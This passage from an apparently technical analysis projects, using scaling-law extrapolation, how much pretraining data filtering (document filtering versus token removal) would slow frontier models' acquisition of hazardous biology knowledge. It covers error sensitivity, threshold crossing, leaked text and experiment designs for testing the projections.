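Extending their existing comparison to pairs of models with a quarter and a sixteenth of 6.9 billion parameters, at the same number of tokens per parameter, would add only about 7% to the compute used for the original pair. The smaller models would probably score too close to chance on WMDP to reveal a gap, but their loss on hazard text would show whether the gap had grown between about 430 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

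## Projecting the gap to frontier compute

Until someone trains larger pairs of filtered and unfiltered models, any projection to the frontier has to start from Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter models, trained with about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and assume a trend from there. Different assumptions that fit the same small models give projections that differ by a factor of several thousand.

### The slowdown a frontier model would need

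A projection needs a target, and the unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues is a convenient one. It took 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train and scored 52.8% on the biology part of WMDP. Suppose a developer filters a model the size of Grok 4, with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and wants it to know no more hazardous biology than that. The slowdown would have to be

5 × 10²⁶ / 2.3 × 10²² ≈ 22,000

This calculation is only illustrative. The target comes from WMDP, a weapons-related benchmark, but the available slowdowns come from loss on medical text. The corpora also differ, and nobody has shown that a model scoring 53% on WMDP is safe to release.

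If the slowdown stopped changing beyond 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, it would stay at 30 for document filtering and 7,000 for token removal. A frontier model trained with document filtering would then match an unfiltered model trained with 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to the estimate for GPT-4 and more than 700 times the target. A frontier model trained with token removal would match an unfiltered model trained with 7 × 10²² FLOP, which is fairly close to the target at about three times as much compute.

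A growing slowdown could make up the difference. If the two families share a loss floor and differ in their exponents, the slowdown follows a power law:

S(C) = S₁ × (C / C₁)^b

Here S₁ is the slowdown measured at compute C₁, and b is 1 minus the filtered exponent divided by the unfiltered one. The frontier is 1.25 million times C₁, so document filtering reaches the target if

b = log(22,000 / 30) / log(1,250,000) ≈ 0.47

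The filtered family's exponent would then be just over half the unfiltered family's. Token removal needs a b of only about 0.08. Setting frontier compute at 10²⁷ FLOP, as for GPT-6 Astra, raises the b needed for document filtering to only 0.49.

### The growth that small models show

For Rathi and Radford's models, b depends on the slowdown of the smallest model, which isn't listed. That model used 1/886 as much compute as the largest. The table shows what different values of its slowdown imply for document filtering, given a slowdown of 30 for the largest model.

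| Slowdown at 61 million parameters | b | Slowdown at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Matching unfiltered compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 34,000 | 1.5 × 10²² |
| 2 | 0.40 | 8,100 | 6.1 × 10²² |
| 5 | 0.26 | 1,200 | 4.1 × 10²³ |
| 10 | 0.16 | 290 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |

The target can be reached only if the value in the smallest model is about 1.2 or less. That would mean the filter had almost no effect at 61 million parameters and then improved steadily as model size increased. This is possible, but it is close to the most favourable case consistent with the data.

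Glarou and Jaggi's PubMed results suggest slower growth, since the loss added by document filtering fell from 0.23 to 0.21 between the two largest model sizes. If there is no loss floor, the unfiltered exponent is between 0.05 and 0.15, and the slowdown at the larger size is 30, then b is between −0.06 and 0.27. Rounding could raise the top of that range to 0.37, and a smaller slowdown would bring all the values closer to zero. Each model was pretrained only once, so chance could easily have moved the estimate further.

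Token removal has a much larger margin for error. It reaches the target if the slowdown in the smallest model was below about 4,000, which is very likely. A higher value would mean that the filtered 61-million-parameter model performed no better than an unfiltered model with about a million parameters. Even if the 7,000 figure is three times too high, the required b is only 0.16. The main weakness is the assumption that a filter for weapons-related biology would be as accurate as the medical one.

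The value of b can't sensibly exceed 1. At 1, extra compute doesn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of the hazard domain, and above 1 it would make them worse at it.

### How errors grow with distance

An error in b multiplies the projected slowdown by the factor by which compute is extrapolated, raised to the power of that error. Over a tenfold increase in compute, an error of 0.1 changes the slowdown by a factor of 1.3. Over the six orders of magnitude to the frontier, the same error changes it about 4-fold, and an error of 0.2 changes it about 17-fold. An estimate for b of 0.47, give or take 0.1, therefore implies a slowdown anywhere from about 5,000-fold to 90,000-fold.

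Some measurements affect the projection far more than others. In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues use a standard result for a straight line fitted to K points on logarithmic axes. An error in point j shifts the prediction by that error times

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū) × (u_j − ū) / Q

where u_j is the logarithm of compute at point j, ū is the average over the fitted points, u* is the value at the target, and Q is the sum of the squared distances from ū. They apply the formula to loss, but it works equally well for the logarithm of the slowdown.

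For Rathi and Radford's six model sizes and a target of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, h is about 1.9 for the largest model and −1.6 for the smallest. Overstating the largest model's slowdown by a factor of two would raise the frontier projection 3.7-fold, while doing the same for the smallest model would cut it to a third. A twofold error at 224 million parameters would change the projection by less than 20%. The sensitivity to the largest model is a problem because the largest slowdown for token removal is the one most likely to depend on extrapolation.

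If each of the six slowdowns had an independent random error of about 26%, the 95% interval for the frontier slowdown would extend by a factor of about four in each direction. With errors of 58%, the factor would be fifteen. Such errors are easy to make. At an unfiltered exponent of 0.05, a 1.2% error in loss is enough to produce the 26% error. The intervals also depend on the straight line continuing for another six orders of magnitude in compute, which is a much bigger source of doubt.

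### Crossing a threshold while the slowdown grows

A growing slowdown doesn't keep a filtered family below a capability threshold forever. Suppose the unfiltered family reaches the threshold at compute T. A filtered model trained with compute C has the hazard knowledge of an unfiltered model trained with C / S(C), so it crosses when

C / S(C) = T

Substituting the power law for S(C) and solving for C gives

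C_cross = C₁ × (S₁ × T / C₁)^(1 / (1 − b))

This has a finite answer for every b below 1, because the compute of the matching unfiltered model grows as C^(1 − b), which is slower than C but has no limit. If b is 0.47, multiplying the filtered model's compute by 10 multiplies the matching unfiltered model's compute by 3.4. The table uses T = 2.3 × 10²² FLOP and a 30-fold slowdown at 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

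| b | Compute at which the filtered family crosses (FLOP) | Slowdown at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 × 10²³ | 30 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 190 |
| 0.4 | 9.9 × 10²⁵ | 4,300 |
| 0.47 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 22,000 |
| 0.6 | 4.9 × 10²⁸ | 2.1 million |

When b is 0.4, the filter becomes more than 100 times as effective by the usual measure between 4 × 10²⁰ and 10²⁶ FLOP, but the family of filtered models still crosses the threshold. Filtering can therefore become more effective with scale even if large filtered models will have the dangerous knowledge.

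The crossing point is even more uncertain than the slowdown. Lowering b from 0.47 to 0.37 lowers the crossing point to 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and raising b to 0.57 raises it to 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will take more than three years to get from the lower value to the higher one. An error in the starting slowdown also produces a larger error in the crossing point. At a b of 0.47, halving the starting slowdown from 30 to 15 lowers the crossing point 3.7-fold, and a twofold error in the threshold changes it by the same factor.

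### A higher floor and a late closing

The power law assumes that both families have the same loss floor. In a hypothetical alternative, both have an exponent of 0.15, but the filtered family has a higher floor, just high enough to produce a slowdown of 30 at 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At Rathi and Radford's six sizes, the slowdowns would be about 4, 5, 8, 12, 20 and 30.

A straight line from the first of these to the last gives a b of 0.29 and predicts a slowdown of about 1,700 at the frontier, but the true slowdown in this example is about 250,000. The filtered family never learns more than an unfiltered model trained with 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so it never crosses the threshold. A difference in floors about four-fifths as large would still prevent the crossing.

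Leaked text could instead let the filtered models catch up unexpectedly. The word list of O'Brien and colleagues missed 2% of hazardous test documents. Suppose a filter similarly misses one in 50 mentions of every relevant fact. The relation that Gu and colleagues measured with invented biographies then gives a delay of about 890-fold. The filtered family would learn what the target model knows by 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whatever trend the small models had shown.

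The published families would show no sign of this. A slowdown that grew from 30 with a b of 0.47 would not reach 890 until 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,400 times the compute of Rathi and Radford's largest model. A filter would have to miss fewer than about one mention in 300 to keep the same knowledge out of models until 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These figures are rough because nobody has tested the relation on hazardous text that gets past a filter.

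| What happens beyond 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Slowdown at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Matching unfiltered compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown stays at 30 | 30 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Late closing, with one mention in 50 leaked | at most 890 | at least 5.6 × 10²³ |
| Slowdown grows from 30 with b = 0.29 | 1,700 | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Slowdown stays at 7,000 (token removal) | 7,000 | 7 × 10²² |
| Slowdown grows from 30 with b = 0.47 | 22,000 | 2.3 × 10²² |
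| Filtered family has a higher floor | 250,000 | 2 × 10²¹ |

All the rows except token removal start from the same measured slowdown of 30, but the highest result among them is more than 8,000 times the lowest.

### Fitting the two families together

To narrow this range, a researcher should fit the hazard-domain losses of both families together instead of first converting them to slowdowns. This avoids having to match each filtered model to an equally weak unfiltered one. Four versions of the fit cover the main possibilities.

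| Exponents | Floors | Constants to estimate | Slowdown at large compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 4 | Constant |
| Different | Same | 5 | Grows as C^b |
| Same | Different | 5 | Grows in proportion to C |
| Different | Different | 6 | Grows in proportion to C |

The last row assumes that the filtered family has the higher floor. The two middle versions have the same number of constants, so the researcher can compare their fits directly. Testing the exponents and floors together is important because, in the invented floor example, someone who assumed equal floors would wrongly conclude that the exponents differed.

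Next, the researcher resamples the pretraining runs a few thousand times, refitting both families and recalculating the slowdown and the crossing point each time. This requires several runs with different random seeds at each model size. In some resamples the filtered family will never cross, which makes an average crossing point meaningless. A better summary would be the range of crossing points that covers, say, 90% of the resamples, along with the share in which the family never crosses. The researcher should repeat this for each plausible threshold and each version of the fit.

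Extra seeds don't correct for poor training settings. According to Lourie and colleagues, random search approaches the best achievable loss at a rate that depends on how many settings matter. After M tries, the remaining shortfall is roughly proportional to M^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of settings. In their example, the quality reached in 100 tries with two effective settings takes about 14 tries with one and about 860 with three. They find that γ falls as models grow, so small models need the most tries, though each try takes little compute. The smallest pair is worth tuning carefully because the smallest size strongly influences the projection.

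### Predicting a hidden larger pair

The best available check is to set aside the largest pair, fit the rest, and test whether the fit predicts its gap. Lourie and colleagues ran this kind of check on ordinary scaling laws. They fitted the laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and predicted the loss of a 268-million-parameter model, which takes about 64 times as much compute as the largest fitted model. The typical error was about 0.004 bits per character. Loss is therefore predictable over a moderate increase in compute when researchers tune their models thoroughly.

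Predicting the gap is harder. Holding out Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter pair would be a weak test, because that pair took only three times as much compute as the next largest. In the invented floor example, a straight line fitted to the five smaller slowdowns predicts a slowdown of 25 at that size, and the true value is 30. Random errors of 26% in each slowdown would hide that difference, yet at the frontier the line and the true curve differ by a factor of more than 100.

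The hidden pair has to be further away. The table compares a straight line fitted to all six published sizes with the invented floor example.

| Hidden pair | Compute (FLOP) | Slowdown predicted by the straight line | Slowdown with a higher floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 billion parameters | 4 × 10²¹ | 53 | 83 |
| 18 billion parameters | 4 × 10²² | 100 | 280 |

With one run per model and errors of 26%, the pair at 18 billion parameters would be enough to reject the straight line at the 95% level. The family would then have seven sizes spanning almost five orders of magnitude in compute. With three seeds at every size, a hidden pair at 5.7 billion parameters would be barely enough, and the family would span almost four orders of magnitude.

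The second design would take about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP in total, not counting the search for good settings. This is slightly more than O'Brien and colleagues used for a single model, and less than a ten-thousandth of a frontier run's compute. Detecting a smaller difference between the floors would require a longer span or more seeds.

Fewer sizes might be enough if they were further apart. Lourie and colleagues recommend a few well-separated scales over many close ones, and used two sizes to fit each law and a third to check it. Projecting the gap probably takes at least four, because two sizes determine a slope, a third shows whether the line bends, and a fourth has to be held out to check the fit.

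It is much easier to distinguish a constant slowdown from a growing one with b = 0.47. With errors of 26%, measurements at the six existing model sizes would determine b to within about 0.08. Publishing the measured values would therefore resolve much of the uncertainty without any new training.

No family of models that anyone could afford to train would rule out the gap closing only at high compute. In the example above, the largest model would have to use more than a million times the compute of the smallest. Planting invented facts in the corpus at known frequencies would be a cheaper test.

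Correctly predicting the gap for a hidden pair is also weak evidence that the prediction will hold for much larger models. Lourie and colleagues compared pre-norm and post-norm transformers but couldn't determine from the held-out models which design would perform better at larger scales, so they gave more weight to the results near their data. Someone judging a frontier filter can't do that, because the decision depends on the gap at frontier compute.

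### What changes besides compute

The projections so far treat a frontier model as a scaled-up version of a small one. At 20 tokens per parameter, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model with 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens, more than 1,100 times as much text as Rathi and Radford used to train their largest model. A corpus that size can't consist only of educational web pages, so a classifier tuned on those pages may catch a smaller share of the hazard text. That would reduce the slowdown even if the power law were otherwise right.

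Labels for training the classifier may also get worse. Rathi and Radford relied on existing models that were far more capable than the ones they were training. They point out that such models get harder to find as the trained model grows, and a developer building the most capable model in the world won't have one. One of their experiments suggests that weak labels would affect token filters less. They trained a large classifier on labels from a much weaker one. The large classifier outperformed the weaker one at the token level but did worse than it at the document level.

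Frontier developers may also train well beyond 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a smaller model for the same compute. At 80 tokens per parameter, the ratio O'Brien and colleagues used, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model with 1 trillion parameters instead of 2 trillion, on twice as much text. If the gap depends on model size and not on training length, as Held and colleagues' results on varieties of English suggest, halving the model would reduce a projected 22,000-fold slowdown to about 11,500-fold. The model would also train on twice as much leaked text, which could matter a lot if it is large enough to learn from that text, and very little otherwise.

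Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards its successes, is harder to account for. Rathi and Radford's models were trained without it. If half of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP went into it, the pretraining compute would be 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the required b would fall only from 0.47 to 0.44. The effect on ability could be much larger. A model that reasons better might derive some of the missing knowledge from the biology left in its training data, and a projection based on pretraining loss would not include this.

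Search tools most directly weaken the link between the slowdown and the danger, because the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking, additional training that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text, gave some protection against this. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with passages supplied in the prompt. For a model whose weights are public, even a 22,000-fold slowdown would therefore limit only what the model knows before anyone modifies it or gives it documents to read.
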